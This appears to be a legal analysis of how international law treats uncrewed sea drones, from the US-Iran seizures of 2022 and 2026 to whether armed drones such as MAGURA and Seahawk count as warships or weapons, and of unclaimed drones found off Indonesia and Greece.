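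The Iranian crews' conduct is better evidence. Fear of terrorism was plausible in the Red Sea, where the Houthis had used explosive boats for years. But crews do not usually hoist a suspected bomb aboard, and the Jamaran's crew hoisted two drones and covered them with a tarpaulin. In the Gulf, the Shahid Baziar was a spy ship rather than an ordinary support vessel, according to Nadimi.

Mark Valencia, who had defended China's position on the glider, was more sympathetic to Iran. In the South China Morning Post's *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels*, he writes that mariners have a customary duty to remove hazards to navigation, but he names no source for it. He describes the towing as a professional contribution to safety. The main treaty on safety of life at sea requires a captain who meets a dangerous derelict to warn other ships and the authorities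 ashore, a much smaller task than towing it away.

Valencia also argues that the Gulf drone may have been in Iran's exclusive economic zone, where the rules on due regard and on consent for scientific equipment apply and where Iran forbids foreign military activity that conflicts with its interests. The United States rejects that ban as a limit on freedom of navigation. Whoever is right, these arguments would support a protest or a demand to leave, but they do not give a coastal state power to take another government's property. They also cannot apply to the Red Sea, because Iran has no coast there.

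Iran, like the United States, is not a party to UNCLOS. Valencia thinks Iran would probably answer that a country outside the convention cannot claim its benefits. That answer would harm Iran considerably, because its own warships depend on the same customary rules of immunity when they operate in distant waters, as the Jamaran was doing.

Nadimi raises an argument that Iran did not make but might. Ships passing through a strait or a foreign territorial sea must keep moving, and a slow craft patrolling under sail may not count as making a "continuous" or "expeditious" passage. The argument has some force in the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran could use it to object to a Saildrone's presence. But both 2022 seizures took place in international waters, where loitering is lawful.

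On 4 September 2022 two senior Iranian officers commented on the seizures. Abdolrahim Mousavi, who commanded the regular armed forces, criticised the use of uncrewed craft in busy shipping routes and said Iran had no interest in keeping them. Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff, said Iran would not tolerate such craft in the path of its vessels and would deal with them in the same way again. Bagheri's warning weakens the safety argument, which depends on a particular craft being dangerous at a particular moment. Mousavi's remark matters more for the law because Iran, like China in 2016, claimed no right to keep what it had taken.

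### Who owned the Saildrones, and whether it matters

The United States again called the craft a "vessel" and demanded it back at once. Valencia doubts that it had immunity. He cites Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College, who explain that a drone that will take part in hostilities must either be designated a warship, as the navy's revised handbook allows, or be launched from one and act as its extension. He points out that the Saildrones apparently set out from a port in Bahrain.

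That rule concerns who may fight, but the Saildrones were taking photographs in peacetime, and their immunity did not depend on a right to fight. Article 96 of UNCLOS, which most states accept as custom, protects state ships on non-commercial service wherever they start from, so a crewed naval survey ship does not lose its immunity by sailing from Bahrain. Valencia's point does defeat the German navy's argument that an uncrewed system shares the immunity of the ship controlling it, because no ship was controlling the Saildrones.

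Article 96 still applies only to ships. A Saildrone is more likely to qualify than a glider because it has a hull and sails on the surface among other traffic. But it carries only its own sensors, so, like a glider, it could fail the American Supreme Court's test for a vessel. The United States would then have to rely on the general immunity of state property.

The evidence suggests that the US Navy owned the drones. Nadimi describes the first as belonging to Task Force 59, NAVCENT said that the 5th Fleet operated the other two, and the Americans told the crew of the Shahid Baziar that the drone was government property. But Saildrones had data links to both the fleet's headquarters in Bahrain and the manufacturer's in California, so the manufacturer could track them and may have helped operate them.

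The Navy did not need to own the drones for them to have immunity, because Article 96 covers ships "owned or operated" by a state. A leased Saildrone under the 5th Fleet's direction would qualify. The claim would be weak only if the company had kept both ownership and control and sold the Navy only the pictures. Even then, Iran would have had no right to take the drones. A foreign warship may board a private ship only on the grounds in Article 110, which also entitles the owner to compensation if the suspicion proves unfounded. In that case, the complaint would have been unlawful interference with a private ship rather than breach of immunity. In wartime, ownership can also determine whether the captor must go to court.

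### The captured Dive-LD

On 8 September 2026 the Revolutionary Guards published video and photographs of an American underwater vehicle that they said their navy had captured in the Strait of Hormuz earlier that day. It was a Dive-LD, built by the defence company Anduril. According to *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026), the craft is 5.8 metres long and can work for up to ten days without returning to base. It can hunt mines, map the seabed, gather intelligence and inspect cables and pipelines.

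The Guards said they had "trapped" one of the American army's most modern submarines. Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, said the drone was an older model with no sensitive data or classified sonar. He said it had been surveying waters in support of American operations and had malfunctioned more than a day before its capture. Navy officials told Reuters that it had been left "dead in the water".

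Two days earlier the Guards had announced an attack on an American uncrewed submarine trying to enter the strait. Binnie, in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, notes that the Guards did not connect the two events. The dates are close enough that an attack could have caused the malfunction, but neither side has said that it did.

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, played down the loss. He wrote that the vehicle was a "mass-produced attritable submarine", meaning one cheap enough to lose, and that it had worked in the region for months. He said it was built for places too dangerous for people, "where capture is an expected possibility". Luckey does not speak for the US government, and his remark is not a legal concession. But his description matches how the law of war treats the craft, as equipment that an enemy may capture.

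### Booty of war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 was between states, so it was subject to the law of naval warfare, the part of the law of armed conflict that governs fighting at sea. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* explains that this law prevails over the law of the sea where the two conflict, because it is more specific. Immunity is one point of conflict. It does not protect a vessel from the enemy in war, so a state that may lawfully sink an enemy naval vessel may also seize it.

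The argument over whether such a craft is a ship mattered much less here than it had in 2016. If the Dive-LD was a ship, it was probably a naval auxiliary, a vessel that a state owns or exclusively controls and uses for the time being to support its armed forces. Ships that collect intelligence are a standard example. Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* quotes the US Commander's Handbook, under which enemy warships and auxiliaries are open to "attack, destruction, or capture anywhere beyond neutral territory". It also quotes the Newport Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare, which treats them as lawful targets "whether manned or unmanned".

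If the Dive-LD was not a ship, it was military equipment, and the rule on booty covered it. Booty is movable military property, such as a tank, radio or drone, that one side takes from the other's armed forces. It immediately becomes the property of the capturing state, not of the soldiers or sailors who took it. Captured warships and auxiliaries also pass immediately to the captor's government.

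Private ships are different. The Institute of International Law (1913), an association of jurists, defined capture as the act by which a warship's commander "substitutes his authority for that of the captain of the enemy ship", subject to a later judgment by a prize court. A prize court is a court of the capturing state that decides whether the taking was lawful and, if it was, transfers ownership. An enemy merchant ship can be captured simply for being an enemy ship, but until a prize court condemns it the captor doesn't own it. (The definition also assumes a captain to displace, which an uncrewed vessel does not have. Taking physical control presumably serves the same purpose.)

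Iran would therefore have needed a prize court only if the Dive-LD had been a private vessel that Anduril ran on its own account. Central Command said that American forces operated it. *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, uses "prize" in the everyday sense.

American law contains the same distinction. *10 U.S.C. § 8851* (2020) applies prize procedure to vessels that American forces capture as prize in war, but it does not limit the right of the Army, Air Force or Space Force to capture enemy property without that procedure. Although the section does not list the Navy, a government that reserves this right for its own forces is poorly placed to deny it to an enemy.

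American arguments from the earlier incidents would also have helped Iran. In 2016 and 2022 the United States insisted that its drones were vessels on government service, because that status brings immunity. In a war the same description fits an auxiliary, which the enemy may attack without warning. Calling the Dive-LD a device would not have protected it either, because Iran could have taken a device as booty.

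The malfunction does not change this result. In peacetime it would have made Iran's safety argument much stronger than for the Saildrones, because a disabled craft in one of the world's busiest straits is a real hazard. By 2026 Iran no longer needed that argument, and the Guards boasted of a trap in their announcement.

The rules on fighting apply equally to both sides, regardless of which side was to blame for the war. Lawyers treat the legality of starting the war as a separate question.

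The legality of the capture could depend on where it happened. The Guards said only that it was at the entrance to the strait, whose waters belong partly to Iran and partly to Oman. Iran was free to capture enemy military craft in its own waters or in international waters outside the strait. The American handbook, which the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) also uses, expressly allows hostilities in a neutral state's exclusive economic zone. If Oman was neutral, a capture in its waters would have been an unlawful breach of its neutrality, and the complaint would have been mainly Oman's to make. The United States would have had trouble joining that complaint, because using a drone there to survey for military operations was also hard to reconcile with Oman's neutrality. But Just Security's experts wrote early in the war that Iranian strikes on Omani territory may have made Oman a party to the conflict,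 whatever its government said.

### Whether a ceasefire applied

The two countries had agreed to stop fighting more than once in 2026. The last formal agreement, a memorandum in June, called for an immediate ceasefire and opened 60 days of talks on a wider peace. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the 60 days ran out in mid-August, as WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026) reported. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) noted that month that two major diplomatic efforts since February had each paused the fighting but had not led to a lasting agreement. The fighting nevertheless died down for most of August.

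That lull had ended before the capture, and no ceasefire was in effect on the day Iran displayed the Dive-LD. The two sides exchanged fire on the last weekend of August. On 1 September Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, offered to return to the June agreement if the United States did the same, according to Fortune's *Iran says it's ready to return to its ceasefire with the US* (2026), which implies that neither side was observing it. American forces bombarded Iran that night, and Iran fired on American allies in the Gulf early the next morning, according to PBS News' *Iran fires on its Gulf neighbors, retaliating for U.S. strikes* (2026). On 8 September itself American forces struck tankers linked to the Revolutionary Guards after attempted attacks on an American warship, according to CBS News' *U.S.-Iran War Updates*.

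A working ceasefire would probably not have changed who owned the drone. A ceasefire suspends the fighting but does not by itself end the armed conflict, and the law of war applies until the conflict ends. The United States had relied on this in April, when it blockaded Iranian ports while saying that it was observing a ceasefire. Just Security called the situation legally surreal, because a blockade is an act of war with no basis in peacetime law and would normally end a ceasefire. Iran called the blockade a blatant violation. The United States could hardly have argued that a truce restored its drones' peacetime immunity after it had used wartime powers at sea during one.

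Taking the drone during a truce might still have broken the truce, depending on its terms. The United States could then have protested, demanded the drone's return under the agreement or resumed fighting. The case would be harder if a truce had held for so long that the war had in fact ended without a peace treaty. Peacetime rules, including immunity, would then have applied again. The war had not come close to ending in this way by September 2026.

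### Why the Saildrones came back and the Dive-LD did not

The United States is not known to have asked for the Dive-LD back, and Iran is not known to have returned it. Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026) contrasted this with 2011, when Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone and President Obama publicly asked for it back. Iran kept that aircraft and later built drones that appeared to copy it. Iranian embassies joked about the 2026 capture, and the one in Hyderabad announced an "unboxing ceremony" by Iran's reverse engineers.

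| | Gulf, August 2022 | Red Sea, September 2022 | Hormuz, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relations** | Peace | Peace | War |
| **Craft** | One Saildrone | Two Saildrones | One Dive-LD |
| **American force at the scene** | Patrol ship and helicopter | Two destroyers and two helicopters | None reported |
| **Time in Iranian hands** | About 4 hours | About 18 hours | Not known to have been returned |
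| **Iran's explanation** | Drifting hazard | Abandoned craft | Captured enemy submarine |

The difference in law explains why the United States had no claim in 2026, but it only partly explains the recovery of the drones in 2022, because a good legal claim isn't enough to get a drone back. The survey ship that watched China take the glider in 2016 was unarmed, and it waited five days for the glider's return. In 2022, the armed patrol ship and destroyers recovered the Saildrones within hours. The 2011 request had no American force behind it and failed, although Iran also had a better case for keeping a spy plane that had come down on its territory.

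The evidence doesn't show whether the outcomes differed because of the war or because of how far away American ships were. The 5th Fleet saw the Red Sea seizure as it happened, and its ships were close by. The Dive-LD was an underwater vehicle that had been out of action for more than a day. If it had broken down in peacetime with no American ship near, Iran might have held it for days while the two governments argued over whether it was a ship. If a destroyer had been nearby in September 2026, its captain could have tried to recover or sink the Dive-LD, and the Iranians could lawfully have fired on him.

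The drones' prices explain little of the difference between the American responses in 2022 and 2026. A Dive-LD cost about $2.5 million, according to a 2024 report that Ali and Brock cite, and the military let it go, saying it was an old model. The Saildrones were built from commercial technology that the Navy did not regard as sensitive, yet the Navy sent two destroyers to recover two of them. In 2022 the Navy was defending a claim that its uncrewed craft could work in international waters without interference, and Bagheri's warning showed that Iran was contesting it. That claim was not at stake in the strait in 2026, when each side was already firing on the other's ships.

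The 2026 capture is therefore weak evidence of what states may do in peacetime. The captured craft was also a survey craft, and every plausible classification of it led to much the same result. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* notes that American forces used other uncrewed craft to attack in this war. Classification matters more for those craft, because under the traditional law of naval warfare only warships may attack at sea.

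## Are armed sea drones warships or weapons?

If only warships may attack at sea, whether a sea drone may attack depends on whether a vessel with nobody aboard can be a warship. The question now arises for both the uncrewed explosive boats Ukraine has used to sink Russian naval ships and the uncrewed vessel the US Navy sent to sea with an aircraft carrier and its escorts in October 2026.

Ukraine's best-known sea drone is the MAGURA. *From technology to law* (Cambridge University Press) lists publicly reported sea drone attacks. In October 2022 sea drones damaged a frigate and a minesweeper at Sevastopol. In 2024 MAGURAs sank a corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship. In 2025 media reported that MAGURAs had also shot down a helicopter and a fighter jet. According to *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024), from the Singapore research school RSIS, the drones had by then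 put at least a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of action.

The American vessel, Seahawk, has three hulls and was designed to run for months without maintenance or a crew. The defence company Leidos delivered it unarmed in 2021, to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) reports that it sailed with the USS Theodore Roosevelt, which left San Diego on 8 October. No uncrewed vessel too large to stow on another ship had deployed with a carrier before.

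The Navy did not say whether Seahawk now carries weapons. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, notes that key questions remain about how the Navy will use such boats. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao gave a hint when he said of the deployment, "Imagine having more guns out there." Another vessel running the same Leidos software test-fired a missile in 2021.

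### Four conditions, two craft

Under Article 29, a warship must first be a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces. *From technology to law* finds that sea drones easily qualify as ships, because they are waterborne craft designed to navigate at sea and no treaty definition of a ship mentions a crew. That conclusion is fairly safe for Seahawk, but less so for the MAGURA if, as Veal and colleagues accept, a craft is a ship when its own state treats it as one. Ukraine is not known to have registered its drones as ships, and it usually calls them "naval drones", "maritime strike drones" or "weapons".

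Some Ukrainian drones may not belong to the armed forces either. Chen and Li (2026), in *The implications of military unmanned maritime vehicles*, report that Ukraine's Security Service, an intelligence and law-enforcement agency, claimed an attack in which an underwater drone damaged a Russian submarine. It is arguable whether the service's boats belong to the armed forces, since Article 29 does not specify whether belonging means ownership, control or responsibility.

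A sea drone can easily meet the condition about external marks by flying a naval ensign or, if it works underwater, having a flag painted on it. Chen and Li foresee navies placing uncrewed craft near important straits in peacetime, possibly disguised as civilian vessels. A craft disguised this way would fail the condition and so could not be a warship.

Whether a sea drone has an officer in command is harder to settle. Imura, writing as a legal adviser to Japan's navy, argues in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* that a commander must know what is being done under his command but need not make every decision or be close to the action. On that view, an officer can command a boat that a person steers remotely, or one that steers itself while a person watches and can overrule it, but not one that nobody supervises.

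*From technology to law* reaches the same result by arguing that software cannot be the commissioned officer, because only persons can join the armed forces. But whether software can be an officer is beside the point, since a state can appoint a human officer to answer for an autonomous boat. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, think in *The Warship's Remote Operator* that such an appointment is enough, because the law mainly requires that someone can be held responsible. But Article 29 lists command as a separate condition, and an officer who cannot give a boat orders after launch is responsible for launching it but is not in command of it.

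The MAGURA and Seahawk both meet this condition for as long as someone can communicate with them. In a press release reproduced in Seapower Magazine's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), Leidos says that Seahawk navigates by itself within the strike group's command system and that operators can control it remotely through alternative communications links. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the awkward case in which the ship controlling the drone is lost. On a crewed warship the next officer takes over, but Seahawk's next officer would be on another ship or ashore. This is feasible because in 2023 the Navy tested control of Seahawk and three similar vessels from a centre in California and from a ship at sea. It would be sensible to name the successor beforehand.

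That leaves the requirement that the ship be "manned by" a disciplined crew, and neither craft is built to have one aboard.

### What the crew condition was for

The condition goes back to a dispute over privateers, which were privately owned ships that governments licensed to attack their enemies. Privateers gave states a cheap navy, but governments did not always control the crews, and abuses followed. The Paris Declaration of 1856 abolished privateering.

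Some states still wanted to use merchant ships in war, but others feared that privateering would return under another name. Hague Convention VII of 1907 therefore set conditions for converting merchant ships into warships. A converted ship gained a warship's rights only if it was under the direct authority and responsibility of the state, carried the external marks of a warship, had a duly commissioned commander and had a crew subject to military discipline. The state also had to announce the conversion in its list of warships. These requirements passed into the High Seas Convention of 1958 and from there into UNCLOS.

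The Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* (2024), by the American naval lawyers Lena Whitehead and Aaron Waldo, adds another purpose, protecting neutral trade. In wartime a warship may stop and search neutral merchant ships, and a captain ordered to stop needed some assurance that the people coming aboard acted for a state and would answer to it.

Both purposes concern who controls the violence and who answers for it, and have little to do with where the crew is. The 1907 text required only that the crew be subject to military discipline. The words "manned by" were added in the drafts of the 1950s. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, find no evidence that anyone in 1907 meant to deny warship status to uncrewed craft, because the question did not arise. The delegates did know about explosive devices that worked without a crew, and they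 dealt with mines and torpedoes as weapons in a separate convention at the same conference.

### Whether the crew can be ashore

The United States has stated most clearly that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship. The 2022 edition of its Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations states that there is "no requirement the commanding officer or crew be physically on board". An uncrewed vessel may be designated a USS, the prefix for commissioned American warships, if an officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means".

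There is a good case for this wide reading. Article 29 does not specify where the crew must be, just as Article 94 does not specify where the master must be. A sailor at a console ashore is under the same orders and the same military law as one on the bridge, so the state keeps the control that the 1907 drafters cared about. Cheema and Sarandinaki add that other states gain from the wide reading, because a government that claims a warship's rights for its drone also accepts a warship's responsibilities.

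By comparison, the handbook defines a military aircraft as one "controlled, manned, or preprogrammed" by a crew under military discipline, and the Pentagon treats all its drones as military aircraft. But a critic can argue that this definition shows how easily drafters could have included remote crews in the definition of a warship if they had wanted to.

*From technology to law* takes the strict view that a ship must have a crew on board to be a warship, and that this requirement is the decisive difference between a warship and a weapon. The study overstates Article 29 when it says the article explicitly requires physical presence. But it is right about ordinary usage. Even Imura, who accepts remote crews, grants that people generally understand "manned" to mean that a crew is aboard.

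The study's better argument is that if states can treat an uncrewed boat as a warship because it suits them, the definition will follow the interests of the largest navies. There is little state practice elsewhere. Australia's classification manual uses the broader term "naval vessels" for remote and autonomous craft, and Ukraine describes its drones as weapons. Nasu and Letts point out that customary law requires practice that is extensive and virtually uniform, which this is not.

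*The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition* agrees with the handbook, but the US Naval War College published it, and Just Security has observed that any bias in the manual is toward the practice of major maritime powers. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can settle a treaty's meaning if it shows that the parties agree, but the United States is not a party to UNCLOS. It is a party to the 1958 convention, which has nearly the same definition, so its practice carries some weight, but one navy's manual cannot show general agreement.

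The strict reading also has an odd result. *From technology to law* accepts that a sea drone would become a warship if it carried even a few sailors to work the guns, although the same officer could still be steering it from the same console and the state's control over it would hardly have changed. For a vessel like Seahawk, the handbook's reading therefore serves the rule's purpose better, provided that the Navy commissions the vessel, names its commander and leaves the controls to military personnel. Other states are still free to reject the handbook's reading.

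Chen, of the China Institute for Marine Affairs, and Li, of the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army, offer a Chinese view, though not an official one. They consider it unsettled whether sea drones can be warships, doubt that one status can fit every type of craft, and want states to clarify the matter by interpreting or amending the law. Mainly, they want international law to restrict where military drones may go, what they may carry and how they may be used in combat. They also note that China's own statutes appear to count underwater drones as ships and require foreign ones to report when they enter its territorial sea. Yan took a different approach in 2016, when she called the American glider a device in order to deny it immunity.

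### The boat as a munition

The Newport Manual takes a generous view of remote crews but does not apply it to the MAGURA. It describes the drones used in the Black Sea as remotely controlled, explosive-laden and expendable, and concludes that they "qualify as weapons". *From technology to law* agrees with the result but objects to the reasoning, because Article 29 does not mention explosives or whether a navy expects to recover the vessel.

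The objection is fair as far as Article 29 goes, but there is a good case for classing a boat built to blow itself up against another ship as ammunition, in which case the question of its crew would not arise. Navies have long used boats this way. Nasu and Letts give the example of the fireship, which a fleet loaded with gunpowder, set alight and left to drift into the enemy. They expect classification to depend on the designer's intention, so a craft meant for a single use is likely to count as a torpedo, while one that its owner can recover and reuse is not. The status of the MAGURAs that reportedly shot down aircraft is therefore in doubt, since a boat can fire at a helicopter without destroying itself. The same model of drone could count as a munition or a small gunboat, depending on the mission.

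If the MAGURA is a weapon, its attacks can still be lawful, because the right to attack belongs to Ukraine, which uses the boat as it would use a torpedo. Nasu and Letts suggest that a drone that is not a warship may attack only if a warship launches it and keeps control of it. That seems too narrow. Armies have long fired on enemy ships from the shore, and a coastal missile battery does not have to be a warship to do so lawfully. The traditional rule limits which vessels may attack, so it does not stop a state's forces on land from sending a weapon out to sea.

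### Whether an attacker has to be a warship

Seahawk would be harder to classify if it carried guns or missiles. It is too large and valuable to be a munition, and Cheema and Sarandinaki reasonably describe such vessels as weapons platforms rather than weapons. On the strict reading, it is not a warship either. It would then be a naval auxiliary, like a refuelling ship, and on the traditional view an auxiliary may not attack.

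Whitehead and Waldo would remove the problem by dropping the traditional view. In their account, the definition of a warship was a convenient summary of how a state in 1907 could meet its obligations, never a separate condition for fighting. The real obligations are the same as on land, and they fall on people rather than ships. Only lawful combatants may carry out an attack, and they must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and refrain from treachery. Whitehead and Waldo give the example of a missile in a container on the deck of an auxiliary with a civilian master. They see no reason why the master needs a commission if military personnel decide on and control the launch, since he is only transporting a munition.

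This argument is persuasive for attacks on enemy warships. The definition of a warship arose to protect neutrals and to end private war, and a missile that naval officers fire at an enemy frigate undermines neither aim. The argument also describes modern fighting better, since an officer on one ship may already direct a missile that another ship launches.

Some of their supporting arguments are weaker. They cite the submarine as an earlier new technology that the law accommodated by regulating the people in control, but submarines always had officers and crews, so they did not test the definition of a warship. They also cite the articles of UNCLOS that let authorised government ships other than warships board and pursue vessels, but those are peacetime police powers. Their position suits the navy they serve, and it is still a minority one. Cheema and Sarandinaki, Nasu and Letts, and the handbook's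 critics all start from the rule that a vessel must be a warship to fight.

The argument is weakest when a drone deals with neutral merchant ships. The old concern is as strong as ever in that case, because a neutral captain who receives an order from an uncrewed boat has even less basis for judging the order than one who faced a privateer.

### Contractors at the controls

Most of the debate has been about whether a crew must be physically on board, but using civilian operators would go more directly against what the 1907 drafters wanted. If a company builds armed drones and its own staff operate them remotely to attack enemy ships under a government contract, those staff are private persons fighting under a state's licence. *From technology to law* would deny such a drone warship status, even if remote crews were otherwise acceptable, because its operators are not under military discipline.

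The American handbook allows civilians to form part of a warship's crew, but it lets only military commanders and personnel direct and carry out hostilities at sea from any platform, crewed or uncrewed, "however classified". Whether a drone's operator is military or civilian therefore matters even if the drone is a weapon, or if Whitehead and Waldo are right that the attacker need not be a warship.

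In 2023, the US Navy's uncrewed vessels Ranger and Mariner sailed with a civilian master mariner on the bridge, according to reports that Cheema and Sarandinaki cite. The civilians had orders to watch and not to interfere unless absolutely necessary. Pressing a large red button would reportedly stop the ship and return manual control to the captain within seconds.

Cheema and Sarandinaki think a civilian captain could make such a vessel an auxiliary. To use it in combat, the Navy would traditionally have to commission it and replace the civilian with a naval officer. One could answer that an officer ashore is in command all along. The red button makes that answer harder to give, because the civilian on the bridge can take the ship away from the officer. (The master of an uncrewed cargo ship may also be a civilian ashore, but there the issue is safety and not the right to fight.)

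How far a contractor can be involved depends on the craft. On a vessel like Seahawk, steering and shooting are separate jobs, so a contractor could plot the course or look after the engines while a naval officer decided whether to fire. On an explosive boat like the MAGURA, the two cannot be separated, because whoever steers it over the last mile is carrying out the attack. Software work can fall between these cases. A company engineer who trains the target-recognition system months before a mission is making a weapon, like any arms manufacturer's employee. One who adjusts it during the mission to help it find a particular ship is much closer to taking part in the attack.

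A drone operator who belongs to the armed forces may not be punished merely for fighting. A civilian operator who takes a direct part in hostilities has no such protection, even if he works in an office far from the sea. The enemy may attack him while he takes part and prosecute him if it captures him. The state that hired him would have failed in its duty to leave the fighting to lawful combatants, and would still be responsible for his attacks under the Commission's Article 8 if he followed its instructions.

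In peacetime, contractors cause fewer problems. The United States claims full immunity for government-owned ships that private firms crew, and for American-flagged ships that it charters for a period. For American ships it charters for a single voyage, it ordinarily claims only freedom from arrest and taxation, and it claims neither protection for foreign-flagged ships it charters. A navy that leases drone boats from a company therefore has reason to check the flag and the type of contract.

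### What else depends on the label

The table sets out the main consequences. It gives the usual view, from which Whitehead and Waldo would depart on the first row.

| | Warship | Auxiliary | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack in war** | Yes | No | Its state may use it to attack |
| **Stop and search merchant ships in war** | Yes | No | No |
| **Passage through foreign territorial seas** | Yes | Yes | No |
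| **Immunity in peacetime** | Yes | Yes | Probably, as state property |
| **Legal review as a weapon** | Only for what it carries | Only for what it carries | Yes |

A drone could make little use of the right to stop and search, because searching means going aboard, reading papers and opening holds, which an empty boat cannot do. A warship also may not fire on a merchant ship on suspicion alone. The merchant ship must have done something to lose its protection, such as refusing to stop or making an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and that would be hard for software to judge. A drone could still watch a blockade line or order ships to halt and wait for sailors to arrive.

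The distinction matters more for rights of passage. A weapon in a foreign territorial sea without permission violates the coastal state's sovereignty, and in some cases its presence may be an unlawful use of force. The handbook claims passage rights for uncrewed vessels that the United States has flagged as ships. It also says that larger ships may deploy other uncrewed systems during innocent passage if the deployment respects the rules of passage. That condition is difficult to meet because the handbook lists launching a military device among the acts that make passage non-innocent.

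Nasu and Letts warn that if navies insist that swarms of lethal drones are warships, more coastal states may tighten their rules for all warships. Some already want notice or permission before any foreign warship passes. Warship status also brings restrictions. Under the Montreux Convention, which governs the Turkish Straits, a navy from outside the Black Sea must give at least 15 days' notice of a warship's transit and may keep it in that sea for no more than 21 days.

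Whether a drone is a warship or a weapon matters mainly for how a state may respond to an attack on it. The label matters less for immunity, because the United States claims immunity for state property of every kind, and in war an enemy may capture the craft either way. According to *From technology to law*, violence against a warship can amount to an armed attack, which entitles the flag state to use force in self-defence. Destroying a weapon would not by itself have that effect, though it might still be an unlawful use of force. If a government calls its drones warships, it therefore becomes a more serious incident when another navy damages one.

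An armed sea drone classed as a weapon needs a legal review that a warship does not. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check that a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful before using it. Ukraine is bound by the protocol. The United States has not joined it, a difference from its allies that Defense One (2023) describes, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. A review is most useful for software that chooses targets. Since the article covers methods as well as weapons, a state should review that software even when it runs on a commissioned warship.

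RSIS raises a humanitarian objection to classing drones as warships. The Second Geneva Convention requires the warring parties to search for the shipwrecked after a battle and take them aboard, and a small drone has no room for them. But the duty falls on the parties, who must take all possible measures, and the convention does not require every vessel to be able to carry survivors. Submarines have little room for them either, and a drone can at least report where survivors are.

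The 1907 convention on mines and torpedoes contains the most practical rules for explosive boats. A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target, and an unanchored mine must do so within an hour after its user loses control of it. *From technology to law* proposes that states adopt the same one-hour limit for sea drones that lose contact with their operators. Nasu and Letts find the torpedo rule hard to apply to self-guiding craft, because it is unclear when a boat that can turn round and search again has missed. The rule arguably already applies to a one-way MAGURA. A stray Ukrainian drone since found off Greece shows that the danger can extend well beyond the Black Sea.

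## Drones found off Indonesia and Greece

When China took the American glider in 2016 and Iran took the Saildrones in 2022, American ships were close enough to demand them back by radio. Fishermen have also found uncrewed craft with no ship in sight and no one claiming them, so the coastal state has to work out who owns them. No owner came forward for the gliders that Indonesian and Philippine fishermen found. In 2026 Greece traced an explosive boat to Ukraine, which at first said it had no information about it and later apologised.

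### Gliders that nobody claimed

On 20 December 2020 a fisherman found an underwater glider, a little over two metres long, near the Selayar islands off southern Sulawesi. The Indonesian navy put it on display two weeks later and said it could not tell which country it came from. Outside analysts thought it resembled the Sea Wing, a glider that an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed and that Chinese research ships had released in the Indian Ocean. No state claimed it. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (2023) notes that China does not seem to have protested to Indonesia, although it reacts when Indonesia detains its fishing boats.

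Philippine fishermen have also found underwater drones. In 2025 the Philippine military said it had examined five that fishermen had recovered since 2022, and that China had probably deployed them. One of them, found off the province of Masbate on 30 December 2024, was marked "HY-119". The letters may stand for Haiyi, the Sea Wing's Chinese name. Masbate is in the middle of the Philippine archipelago, far from the reefs that China and the Philippines dispute.

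A resemblance or a marking suggests who built a glider, but the builder may have sold or lent it. The Chinese government could have settled the matter by asking for the gliders back, but it had good reasons not to.

Selayar is part of Indonesia, an archipelagic state, and UNCLOS gives such states sovereignty over the waters between their islands. Foreign ships may pass through these waters but may not carry out surveys without permission, and underwater vehicles in innocent passage must surface and show their flag. A glider is designed to collect data underwater. To claim immunity for it, China would have had to acknowledge that it was Chinese, and Indonesia could then have asked what it was doing there. China would also have had trouble reconciling its position with its own statutes, which appear to require foreign underwater drones to report when they enter its territorial sea.

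Because China did not claim the glider, it lost the device, any data it held and any say in what the Indonesian navy did with it. China probably kept legal ownership. The United States and several other naval powers hold that a state keeps its title to a sunken warship until it expressly gives it up, and the same reasoning would cover a lost glider. But if the owner does not assert its title, the title does not stop a foreign navy from opening the hull.

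In the longer term, silence weakens a government's claim that its gliders are immune. Washington protested publicly in 2016 and 2022 partly to build a record of claiming immunity for its uncrewed craft. A government that lets its gliders go without protest builds no such record, and The Strategist regards the immunity of state craft that are not ships as unsettled. Under Article 45 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state can lose a claim by acquiescing in its lapse, but silence amounts to acquiescence only when the circumstances call for a reply. China could argue that they did not, because Indonesia never formally accused it.

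Indonesia gained from this too. It could examine the glider without anyone objecting and avoided a quarrel with a large trading partner, but it gave up the chance to demand an apology or a promise that the surveys would stop. Both governments could leave the matter there because a small unarmed glider is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas the drone found off Greece was more dangerous.

### The boat in the cave

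On 7 May 2026 fishermen near Cape Doukato, on the Greek island of Lefkada in the Ionian Sea, found a black uncrewed boat in a coastal cave with its engine still running. They towed it to the port of Vasiliki and handed it to the coastguard, Schrijver (2026) writes in *A 'Wandering Cossack' in the Mediterranean*. It was moved to a naval base on the mainland the next day, according to AP (2026).

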